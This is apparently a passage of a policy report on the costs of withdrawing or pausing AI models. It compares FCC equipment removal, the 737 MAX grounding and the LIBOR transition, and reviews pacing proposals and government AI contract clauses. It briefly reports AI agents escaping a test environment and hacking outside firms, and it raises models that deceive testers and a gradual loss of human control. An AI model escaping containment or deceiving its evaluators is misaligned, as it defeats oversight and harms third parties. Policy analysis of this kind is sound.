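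Congress authorised the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024, nearly five years after passing the law. The FCC borrowed it from the Treasury and gave most carriers until 8 May 2026 to finish. By 15 June, carriers had certified that the work was complete for 53 of 126 applications, or 42%. This figure excludes partly finished projects, so it probably understates how much of the equipment carriers have removed.

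The missing money clearly caused much of the delay, but even with full funding, most carriers did not finish within a year. In their latest progress reports, about 35% of carriers described trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% six months earlier. About 15% reported a shortage of workers, 15% bad weather and 11% trouble with permits or site access. Carriers had a reason to stress these problems, because the FCC can extend a deadline only if the delay is not the carrier's fault.

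The FCC granted 26 extensions in May and four more in June (Neenan 2026, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*). In March it had rejected two requests, from a Texas school district and WorldCell Solutions, because the applicants had not justified the delay (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Rejects Rip-And-Replace Extension Requests*). Level 3, a large carrier, has until May 2027, although its share of the money covers only about 30% of its approved costs.

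By the end of May 2026, the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, about 30% of the original estimate. It has since repaid the Treasury loan, partly with money from a June auction of radio frequencies (RBR's *FCC Repays Big Treasury Loan Following Auction Success*), so the government could afford the programme. But it had agreed that the equipment should be removed without agreeing to cover the cost of switching, and the carriers that had to do the work could not pay for it themselves.

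A developer that hosts its own model would not face most of these obstacles, because it can cut off access from its own offices, whereas replacing network equipment means sending crews to sites across the country. A closer AI comparison is the copies of Claude on the Defense Department's closed networks, which Anthropic could not switch off and whose replacements needed new approvals. The danger was also different in that a hostile government might never use the equipment against Americans, which made it easier to put up with the risk for another year.

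### The grounding of the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor. False readings from that sensor led MCAS to force Lion Air Flight 610 into a dive in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 into another in March 2019. The pilots could not stop the dives, and the crashes killed 346 people.

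After the first 737 MAX crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the plane keep flying and ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2018, the agency estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every two or three years. Officials seem to have judged that the instructions would reduce the risk enough until the new software was ready. There is little sign that they worried about airlines having too few aircraft.

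Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed on Sunday 10 March 2019. China grounded the 737 MAX the next day, and the European Union did so on Tuesday. That day, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, phoned President Trump to assure him the aircraft was safe, and the FAA said it had no basis for grounding it. On Wednesday, new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage linked the crash to an earlier 737 MAX crash, and the FAA grounded the aircraft, three days after the second crash and more than four months after the first.

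The ban on the 737 MAX lasted 20 months. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) required owners to make repairs, carry out maintenance and give pilots new training before each aircraft could fly passengers again. Aviation authorities from other countries also reviewed Boeing's changes, according to FlightGlobal (2020). Their involvement supported the FAA's decision to lift the ban when the agency's own judgement was in doubt.

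Boeing paid for most of the 737 MAX grounding. In January 2020, it estimated the cost at $18.6 billion, including compensation for airlines. It had kept building the aircraft for most of 2019 because stopping would have hurt its suppliers and workers. When the ban ended, it had about 450 finished jets that it had been unable to deliver, according to Business Traveler USA's *FAA Lifts Ban on 737 Max* (2020). Southwest, the American airline with the most 737 MAXs, estimated its lost operating profit for 2019 at $828 million.

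Airlines could keep flying because they had other aircraft. Of the 387 MAXs in service worldwide, 72 were registered in the United States. Southwest had 34 in a fleet of about 750. If the fault had been discovered ten years later, airlines might have had thousands of MAXs, and grounding them would have cancelled far more flights. From March 2020, the pandemic also left airlines with more aircraft than they could use, so the last eight months of the ban cost them much less than in a normal year.

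Lock-in affected the 737 MAX before the crashes. Airlines wanted a new aircraft that their existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. Congressional investigators found that Boeing had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Low switching costs helped sell the aircraft, but they also gave Boeing a strong reason to present it as almost the same as its predecessor, and the company left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

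An AI model's danger may be much harder to establish than a fault that causes two similar crashes in five months, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. Engineers could trace the crashes to one function and rewrite it, but nobody can yet confirm by inspecting a model's weights that a dangerous ability is gone. Passengers whose flights were cancelled moved to aircraft without the fault, so displacement was not a problem.

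### How LIBOR ended

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was supposed to measure what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Each day, each bank on a panel estimated its own borrowing costs. An administrator discarded the highest quarter and the lowest quarter of the estimates and averaged the rest. Lenders used the result to set the interest on mortgages and business loans, and traders used it in derivatives, which are contracts whose payments depend on a rate or price.

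LIBOR was easy to manipulate because a trader could ask a colleague to submit an estimate that favoured the bank's own bets. Barclays admitted to this in 2012, and regulators eventually fined banks about $9 billion over such schemes. LIBOR's deeper weakness was that banks made fewer of the loans it was meant to measure after the 2008 financial crisis, so their estimates were often close to guesswork. On a typical day, banks did about $500 million of the borrowing that the three-month dollar rate was meant to measure, yet that rate helped determine payments on trillions of dollars of contracts.

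In July 2017, Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), announced that the agency would no longer press banks to submit LIBOR estimates after 2021. The banks were glad to stop, since submitting estimates earned them little and exposed them to lawsuits. But companies kept signing new LIBOR contracts, and more than three years' warning did not reduce the market's dependence on the rate. A committee convened by the Federal Reserve estimated that contracts tied to dollar LIBOR rose from about $199 trillion at the end of 2016 to $223 trillion at the end of 2020. Most of that is the face value of derivatives, on which far less money changes hands.

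American regulators then told banks to stop using dollar LIBOR in new contracts by the end of 2021. They let the main dollar rates continue until June 2023 so that more of the old contracts could expire. About a third of the $223 trillion would still be outstanding after that date.

Those contracts needed another rate, and many already had a fallback clause for choosing one. But lawyers had written most of these clauses to cover only a day or two without LIBOR. Some required the lender to ask several banks for quotes, which the banks would probably have refused to give. Others kept the last published rate, which would have turned a variable rate into a fixed one. If the last rate was 5.5% and market rates later fell to 2%, a company that had issued a $10 million bond would have paid an extra $350,000 a year.

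Better clauses named a replacement, usually the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR). SOFR is calculated from about a trillion dollars of actual overnight loans a day, so it is much harder to manipulate. It also tends to be lower than LIBOR because borrowers put up US government bonds as security. To avoid shifting money from lenders to borrowers, the industry added to SOFR the median difference between the two rates over the previous five years. That difference was 0.26161 percentage points for the three-month rate, so a company that used to pay LIBOR plus 2% would now pay SOFR plus about 2.26%.

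Renegotiating every derivative separately would have taken far too long. In October 2020, the industry's trade association, ISDA, published a protocol that any firm could sign to add the new clauses to all of its existing derivatives with every other signatory. More than 12,000 firms had signed by the time it took effect in January 2021. The clauses applied if LIBOR disappeared or if the FCA declared that it no longer reflected the market, so firms could abandon a bad rate while someone was still publishing it.

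Bonds were harder to change because a new interest rate often required every bondholder's consent. In March 2022, Congress passed a law that automatically moved contracts without a workable fallback clause to a rate based on SOFR. The law also protected lenders from lawsuits over the change.

Some contracts under other countries' laws still had no solution. For these, the FCA ordered LIBOR's administrator to keep publishing some rates under the old name, but to calculate them as a SOFR-based rate plus the fixed adjustment, with no estimates from banks. The FCA banned the use of this "synthetic" LIBOR in new contracts and ended the last dollar versions on 30 September 2024, more than seven years after Bailey's speech.

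Nobody seems to have published an official figure for the total cost. Banks and companies spent money on lawyers, new software and staff time, but the change caused no serious disruption in financial markets. By the time LIBOR ended, SOFR had been in use for years, the ban on new LIBOR contracts had stopped their number from growing, and there was a fallback for contracts that nobody could amend.

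AI contracts can also have fallback clauses, but the model they name may not do the same job. A formula could replace LIBOR because a contract needed only a number that both sides would accept, whereas a hospital needs correct answers, and its staff would have to check that the substitute model gives them. Regulators could also spend seven years replacing LIBOR because closer supervision had made manipulation less likely in the meantime, while a developer might have only a few hours to withdraw a dangerous model.

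### Why the hard cases are the ones people remember

Two delays and two completed removals don't show how often dependence obstructs a removal. Removals that take years attract investigations and reports to Congress, while a quick recall of a product with good substitutes soon drops out of the news. For example, about two million people were taking the painkiller Vioxx when Merck withdrew it in September 2004. The company stopped selling it worldwide at once, and patients could switch to other painkillers.

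The same bias affects the evidence about medicines. ProPublica searched for exemptions, so its count of more than 20 factories leaves out any that the FDA banned without exempting a product. Even a factory with exemptions can lose most of its American sales. When the FDA banned a Viatris factory in India in December 2024, it blocked seven of the 11 affected products and exempted the other four, according to Citeline's *US FDA Blocks 11 Viatris Products, Except Four With Shortage Concerns*. By August 2025, the FDA had lifted its bans on most of the factories in ProPublica's list after they fixed their problems.

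But the record can also understate the effect of dependence. If officials never try to remove a product because too many people need it, there is no delay to measure. The FDA's exemptions went largely unnoticed for about 12 years, until reporters pieced them together from old lists of banned factories. Similar cases may still be hidden. Famous cases are therefore better evidence of how dependence slows a removal than of how often it does.

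### Comparing the four cases

The 737 MAX is the only one of the four that officials withdrew before a repair or replacement was ready. Airlines had other aircraft, and after two similar crashes few people outside Boeing defended keeping the MAX in service. In the other three cases, officials waited for a substitute or made exceptions until one was available. A government that has to withdraw an AI model will probably do the same if essential users have no fallback, unless the harm is as obvious as a plane crash.

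Who bears the losses from a withdrawal also matters. Boeing and the airlines bore the $18.6 billion cost of the FAA's action, so the FAA did not have to wait for Congress to fund it. The FCC did have to wait for public money. A total ban on the medicines would have delayed patients' treatment, and officials could not have made up for that afterwards.

The LIBOR transition was completed, but it took longer than the Huawei and ZTE programme had been running by mid-2026. The transition's main advantage was that regulators set an end date, stopped people from signing new LIBOR contracts and provided for existing contracts that could not be changed.

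| | Banned factories' medicines | Huawei and ZTE equipment | Boeing 737 MAX | LIBOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Contaminated or ineffective drugs | Spying or disruption by China | Crashes caused by flight software | Manipulation and guesswork |
| Dependence | Patients with few other suppliers | Small carriers and their customers | Airlines, which had other aircraft | Contracts worth $223 trillion at the end of 2020 |
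| Who decided | FDA officials, mostly out of public view | Congress and the FCC | The FAA, after China and the EU | British and American regulators, with help from Congress |
| Time taken | Eight years to ban Sun's factory; some drugs still exempt in 2025 | More than six years; 42% of applications complete | Three days after the second crash; grounded for 20 months | More than seven years |
| Known cost | Harm to patients unknown | $4.98 billion in approved estimates | $18.6 billion, by Boeing's estimate | No official total |
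| What made the difference | Fear of shortages | Missing money, then scarce equipment and workers | Obvious harm and spare aircraft | A ready substitute and a ban on new contracts |
| How a hosted AI model differs | No separate batches to test | The developer can switch it off remotely | Harm is harder to trace, and other models may share the danger | No formula can replace it |

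## Pausing all frontier models instead of withdrawing one

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, customers could go back to Opus 4.8. But all frontier models may share a danger. Researchers might find that any model above a certain level of ability can help an amateur make a biological weapon, or that the training methods all developers use produce models that deceive their testers. Withdrawing one model would then leave most of the danger in place, but customers would have nothing to switch to if all of them were withdrawn.

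### What customers lose without a substitute

If all frontier models are paused, a company that has tested Claude, GPT and Gemini on the same task is no better off than one that has only used Claude, because neither has another frontier model to switch to. In the earlier formula for the withdrawal cost, *W*, each customer either moved to a substitute or stopped work. During a pause, customers can only stop, so an 18-day withdrawal costs each one $180,000 instead of $78,000.

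Every other developer's customers face the same loss. If four developers have 10,000 such customers each, *W* is $7.2 billion, compared with $780 million for withdrawing one developer's model. But malicious users can't switch to another frontier model either. Suppose they would cause $100 billion of harm, and would still cause 90% of it with the other three models if only one were withdrawn. Withdrawing that one model is worthwhile if the chance of harm exceeds 7.8%. Withdrawing all four is worthwhile above 7.2%, because it costs about nine times as much but prevents ten times as much harm.

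The comparison changes if the withdrawal lasts 90 days instead of 18. A customer with a substitute loses $150,000, about twice as much, because it pays to switch only once. A customer without one loses $900,000, five times as much. *W* for all four models rises to $36 billion, so the chance of harm would have to exceed 36% to justify withdrawing them, unless the longer withdrawal also prevented more harm.

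Customers could reduce these losses by switching to an older generation of models, if it was still in service and lacked the dangerous ability. If setup cost each customer $60,000 and poorer results cost $3,000 a day, each would lose $114,000 over the 18 days. Customers could also switch to open-weight models, which nobody can recall, but malicious users could switch to them too if those models had the same dangerous ability.

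### Stopping training, releases or use

| Measure | What existing customers lose at once | What they lose later | Where the danger remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training new models | Nothing | Improvements that developers have yet to make | In every model already trained |
| Stop releasing new models | Nothing | Improvements that developers have made but cannot sell | In deployed models and new ones inside the companies |
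| Withdraw deployed models | The service, or whatever it does better than an older model | The time it takes to restart their work | In copies that nobody can recall |

Stopping training can even benefit customers for a while, because it frees computers to serve them. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested moving some of Meta's computing power from research to running models (Leicht 2026, *Putting Pacing Into Practice*).

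OpenAI paused training in July 2026, after its AI agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The models customers were already using did not depend on the training runs that OpenAI stopped.

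A pause therefore causes customers little disruption, but it does nothing about a danger in the models they already use, and dependence on those models keeps growing. If each developer in the example gained 200 customers a week, a six-month pause would leave it with 5,200 more customers to disrupt if it later had to withdraw its model. A pause makes sense when people expect the danger to come from the next generation of models, or when researchers need time to understand it.

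### Why a pause still meets resistance

People resist a pause because they have already made decisions that depend on getting better models. Developers have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power, and their investors have paid for expected growth. A customer may have stopped training junior staff because it expected next year's model to do their work. If that model never arrives, the customer will have too few trained staff to do the work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment" in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Companies and workers invest less in human skills as soon as they expect AI to replace them, which makes replacement more likely and AI harder to do without.

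On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next models by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The rise counts against the idea that investors punish any delay, but it is weak evidence about how they would react to a long pause, because the delay was short and the shares had fallen below their offering price the week before. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), still saw investor pressure in another part of the announcement, a waiting period much shorter than the one Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended for the industry.

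### Whether people could take the work back

Customers would lose less from a pause of all frontier models if their staff could do the work without AI, as some Defense Department staff did when they returned to Excel. Their ability to do so depends on whether they keep their skills while AI does the work.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during the examination. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and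 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors may have grown less attentive or less skilled, but the study was observational and other things changed too. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Tired doctors might have missed more adenomas whether or not they had used AI. The detection rate with AI was only 25.3%, lower than the doctors' rate without it a few months earlier. AI usually raises detection, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients probably explains part of the fall. But the doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI, and people who never practise without it might lose more skill.

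Experiments give firmer evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues let some Turkish high-school students use GPT-4 while practising mathematics. These students solved 48% more of the practice problems than students who practised without it, but did 17% worse in an exam where nobody could use it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, and those without averaged 67%.

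Together, the two experiments suggest that a company could go back to doing its work without AI in the first few years after adopting it, while it still has people who learned the job without AI, but might struggle once they have left. Neither experiment shows experts forgetting what they know, but the number of experts a company keeps matters as much as their skill. An insurer that has kept ten of its 100 claims staff could read only about a tenth of its claims by hand, even if all ten were as good as ever.

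### Developers' reliance on their own models

AI developers may find it especially hard to do without AI. By mid-2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products, according to company figures cited in Dace's *The Lab Built to Slow AI Down*. A typical engineer was adding about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Claude's share was over 90% in September, according to Anthropic's October prospectus.

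These figures overstate Anthropic's loss in one respect, because code that Claude has already written would keep working without Claude. The company would write new code more slowly, and it might be unable to change old code that no employee fully understands. According to The Straits Times, the evaluation organisation METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

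This reliance could prolong a pause of all frontier models. If AI also doubled the speed of safety research, which METR's figure does not show, a repair that takes 18 days with the models would take 36 without them, and customers' losses in the example would double to $14.4 billion. Anthropic already uses its models for this kind of work. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the models did much of the searching that uncovered more than 18,000 security problems in the company's own systems.

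A developer could keep a withdrawn model running only for safety work. That would be reasonable if the danger was misuse by outsiders. If the danger was that models deceive the people who check them, using one of those models to look for the fault would be much riskier, and the developer would need people who could do the research themselves.

### When reliance grows past the point of return

Kulveit and colleagues think society's reliance on AI could become impossible to reverse even if AI's abilities never jump suddenly and no AI tries to seize power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures broadly serve people, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and so have to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content. If AI does the work, that need disappears. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to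 listen to its citizens, and people who earn little have less influence as consumers. AI companies can also spend their growing profits on shaping the laws that govern them. Eventually, people might be unable to influence what happens to them, or even to meet their basic needs.

Competition drives the process, because a company that insists on close human oversight will fall behind one that lets AI decide. It therefore cannot easily keep staff in reserve for a withdrawal unless its rivals do too. If this is right, *W* will grow even when every customer can see the danger of depending on AI. The people who would order a withdrawal may also lose the power to do so.

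Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice their loss of influence and stop it, because losing influence in one area makes it harder to defend in another. Recent politics gives some reason to think people would. A broad voter backlash against AI helped define the US midterm elections in November 2026, and the Democrats' leader in the House had promised to make AI regulation a top priority, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. But most voters still earn their living by working, so we can't infer from the election what would happen once they no longer did.

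*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they combine a gradual loss of human power with uninterrupted technological progress. Governments might interrupt that progress, so the argument is less convincing as a forecast than as a warning about what could happen if nobody acts while people can still order a pause.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei ask for

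*Coordinated Pausing* is an earlier proposal for developers to stop together, based on tests for dangerous abilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities. The newer proposals mostly aim to slow AI development instead of halting it.

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" was published on 28 July 2026, and by the next day more than 1,200 AI company employees had signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to control the pace of automated AI development. According to the text, most of which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder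 noted that the letter asks for the ability to brake, not for a stop or pause.

Amodei signed the letter and called for a slowdown himself in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlines a law for frontier developers. He still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks developers can build it safely.

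| Proposal | What it would do | Immediate cost to existing customers |
|---|---|---|
| The July letter | Develop ways to slow AI development if necessary | None |
| Risk assessments | Make companies assess each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally | None |
| Testing and auditing | Require outside tests, and let the government block releases, training and internal use | None, unless the government also blocks a model already on sale |
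| Embedded evaluators | Give outside experts roughly the access that employees have | None |
| Speed limit | Make developers wait 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build its successors | None |
| Capability thresholds | Block training or deployment of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities | None for models below the threshold |

Anthropic has begun to adopt parts of this approach. Besides delaying training, it has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse, though customers keep the models they already have. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make future ones more capable.

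The waiting period would do little to limit lock-in, however, because it restricts only how a developer uses a new model in its own research. The developer could still sell the model. At 200 new customers a week, a model released on the first day of a 90-day wait would have about 2,600 customers by the end. If researchers discovered a danger during the wait, the developer would have to withdraw a model that customers were already using, a problem that testing before release avoids.

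### Objections to pacing

Some critics think the proposals are far too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14 days would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to the rule throughout. The company's six-week training delay would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These are medians from a very uncertain model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can thus lose much of its lead to a delay that gains society only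 a few days.

Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) also wants developers to stop and finds the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate.

Others distrust the companies' motives. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's warnings about AI and its support for regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to suit itself. In *Frontier Overhangs* (2026), Thompson accepts that the wish to slow down may be sincere but argues that the extra time would also serve the leading developers' strategic interests. Even if these critics are right about the motives, the policy could still be right. OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict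 limits on the same day as Anthropic (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026), so limits are less likely to favour Anthropic alone, though all three might gain from rules that smaller competitors found hard to meet.

It is also hard to define a limit that developers cannot evade. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but warns of drawbacks. The measure does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could stay within the limit and still make its model more capable. Leicht thinks limits on computing power are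 also fairly easy to game.

Slowing down in one country could also shift the danger to another, much as withdrawing one model can send its users to a rival. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that American limits would slow Chinese developers too, because the American models they learn from would be less capable and the methods they could steal would be weaker. That would reduce this shift but not eliminate it, since Chinese developers also do their own research. Lifland therefore thinks the many-year slowdown he considers necessary would probably require an agreement with China.

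## Contract terms that keep or give away the right to withdraw

Most plans to pace AI development would need new laws, but developers can already set the conditions for withdrawing a model in their contracts. Large suppliers' standard terms give them a lot of freedom to withdraw models. Customers who cannot easily do without a model, such as government agencies and banks, have reason to ask for firmer promises of continued access.

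### What suppliers' standard terms allow

The table summarises the standard business terms that four suppliers published in 2025 and their usual notice periods for retiring models. Suppliers revise these terms often, and large customers negotiate their own.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for suspending access | Misuse, a threat to the service or a legal bar | Serious misuse, a legal duty or a credible risk of harm | Misuse, a threat to the service or other customers, or a legal duty | Use that is unlawful, insecure or likely to create liability |
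| Usual notice of retirement | 60 days for public models | Six months for generally available models | 12 months for a whole service | Six months for models on Bedrock |
| Uptime promise | None in the standard terms | Only with some premium plans | Targets for particular services | 99.9% a month for Bedrock |
| Refunds or credits for downtime | None promised | Only with some premium plans | Credits on later bills | Credits on later bills |
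| Limit on damages | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |

Suppliers seem to have written their grounds for suspension mainly to deal with customers who misbehave. OpenAI's terms come closest to covering a dangerous model, because they allow suspension for a credible risk of harm to anyone, and its retirement policy makes an exception for safety. Anthropic could cite a legal bar in June because it was under a government order. If it discovered a danger by itself, it might have to argue that the model threatened the service. Google and AWS can shorten their 12 months' notice for security reasons, but a model that helps someone make a biological weapon may not be the kind of security problem their lawyers meant.

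All four companies could probably justify withdrawing a model immediately in a real emergency, and doing so would cost them little under these terms. The terms exclude liability for lost profits and most other indirect losses, and Anthropic's also exclude liability for the consequences of a suspension. AWS does not count a suspension that its contract permits as downtime.

These exclusions protect a developer much more than the limit on damages does. In the earlier example, an 18-day withdrawal cost each of 10,000 customers $78,000. If each pays the developer $200 a day, a year's fees come to $73,000, so a limit of one year's fees would still let each customer recover almost the whole loss. Without the exclusions, the developer could therefore owe $730 million in total. A large customer that negotiates the exclusions away makes a withdrawal far more expensive for the developer.

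### The US government's draft of March 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts that federal agencies use to buy goods and services. On 6 March 2026, it released a draft clause for contracts involving AI, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It had no exception for a supplier that came to believe its system was dangerous.

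The licence gave permission to use a service, which is not quite the same as a duty to keep it running. It also covered an AI system rather than a named model, so a supplier that replaced one model with another could argue that it had honoured the licence. A supplier that switched off a model and offered no replacement would have had a much weaker case.

The draft also barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", though it would not have required suppliers to retrain their models. The Coalition for Government Procurement, a trade association, objected in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* that this ban could apply to the safeguards that stop models from explaining how to build weapons, and asked GSA to exempt safety refusals.

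A ban on refusals could make withdrawal more likely as well as more difficult. Anthropic added a filter to bring back Fable 5. A supplier that could not do this for its government customers would have to either leave the danger in place or shut the model down. GSA probably did not intend to ban every safeguard, because the same draft required contractors to report within seven days any change that weakened safety guardrails.

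Before discontinuing or replacing a model, a contractor had to make a reasonable effort to give the government access to its successor while the old model was still running. The overlap was to be at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. This suits an ordinary retirement, but in an emergency the dangerous model would have to stay on so that agencies could compare it with the new one. There may also be no successor, as when Fable 5 disappeared and customers went back to an older model.

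"Reasonable effort" would probably excuse a contractor that had to prevent a disaster. But the draft left this unclear, so the contractor's lawyers might have had to decide in the few hours available. GSA also made the clause override suppliers' own terms, so a supplier could not have relied on its usual right to suspend access where the two conflicted. An agency and a supplier could have agreed to change the licence and the successor rule for a particular order, including by adding a safety exception.

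Other parts of the draft would have made withdrawal easier. They would have required contractors to let agencies export their data and conversation histories in open formats, and banned proprietary formats that made agencies dependent on one supplier. An agency that could take its records elsewhere would lose less if its model were withdrawn.

### Why a government wants continuity

The notice that accompanied the next draft, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), stated that the clause was meant to safeguard data. The timing suggests a further motive. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* pointed out that the March draft appeared soon after the government's dispute with Anthropic over "all lawful purposes".

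There is a good case for continuity. An agency that pays benefits cannot close for a month while it tests another model. A supplier that can cut off an agency at will can use that power in a dispute over price or policy. Many people would also rather have elected officials than a private company decide which lawful tasks the government may carry out. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, adds that a forced change of model with no time for testing takes engineers away from their planned work, which is a problem for private buyers as well as agencies.

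These arguments are strongest when a supplier retires a model to save money or because it dislikes a lawful use, and weaker when the model is dangerous, since the agency using it may be among the victims. But the government and its supplier may disagree about which case applies, as the Defense Department and Anthropic did over autonomous weapons, so a buyer will want the contract to define a safety withdrawal narrowly.

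### What GSA changed in June and September

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June, five days after Anthropic switched off Fable 5. The licence was still irrevocable, but new wording quoted in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) limited it to the work described in the contract and to the model's "commercially available features". A developer that had withdrawn a model from every customer could argue that the model was no longer commercially available.

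Lawyers disagree about whether GSA removed the ban on refusals. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that it did. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, list the ban among the provisions that were largely unchanged. Venable's summary of the June licence leaves out the item that contained the ban in March, which is slight evidence that GSA removed it.

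The most useful revision for a developer facing an emergency was to the notice rules. A contractor had to give 30 days' notice of a planned change. For an emergency or unplanned change, Letson and colleagues report that it had to notify the government immediately and then describe any available repair or rollback. Pullin and colleagues describe the deadline as "as soon as practicable". On either account, a contractor could act first and explain afterwards. However, the June draft no longer let an agency and a supplier revise the terms between themselves for each order; any adjustment needed the contracting officer's written authorisation.

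Many companies that sell AI to the government do not develop the models themselves. In August 2026, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement explained in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* that large developers sell on standard terms they will not negotiate. A contractor therefore cannot make them give notice of a change and may learn of one only from published release notes. It could promise the government 30 days' notice and then break that promise because of a developer's decision it had no part in.

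GSA issued the final clause in late September, and it took effect on 19 October. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it is a class deviation, a policy that GSA can apply before completing the usual rulemaking, which is still to come. The clause still overrides conflicting commercial terms. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

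The final clause keeps the 30-day and 15-day periods for testing a successor, and still only requires contractors to make reasonable efforts to provide them. It also addresses the contractors' complaint with an exception for models whose retirement another company controls. In that case, Zava explains, the contractor has to tell the agency within five business days of hearing about the retirement and do its best to provide the successor once there is one. A company that resells Claude to an agency would be unlikely to breach this part of the clause just because Anthropic had withdrawn a model. A developer that sells directly to the government cannot use this exception.

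The government's right to stop using a model is now much broader than its supplier's right to stop providing one. The June draft let the government suspend a model until the contractor fixed its performance, whereas the final clause allows suspension "at any time". Will reports that if the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failings, the contractor may have to pay the cost of removing the model, up to 25% of the affected order. Under the June draft, a contractor owed these costs only if it had failed to correct a breach of GSA's rules on political neutrality and accuracy after a written warning, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

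Neither Will nor Zava reports a further change to the irrevocable licence. The coming rulemaking will include public comments, so developers and safety groups can ask for an explicit rule on safety withdrawals.

### Financial firms that must plan to leave

The European Union approaches continuity differently, by requiring some customers to prepare for losing a supplier. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Under Article 28, a firm needs an exit plan for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. It must identify alternatives, work out how to move its data to another supplier or bring the work in-house, and test the plan sufficiently. It must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business or harming its clients.

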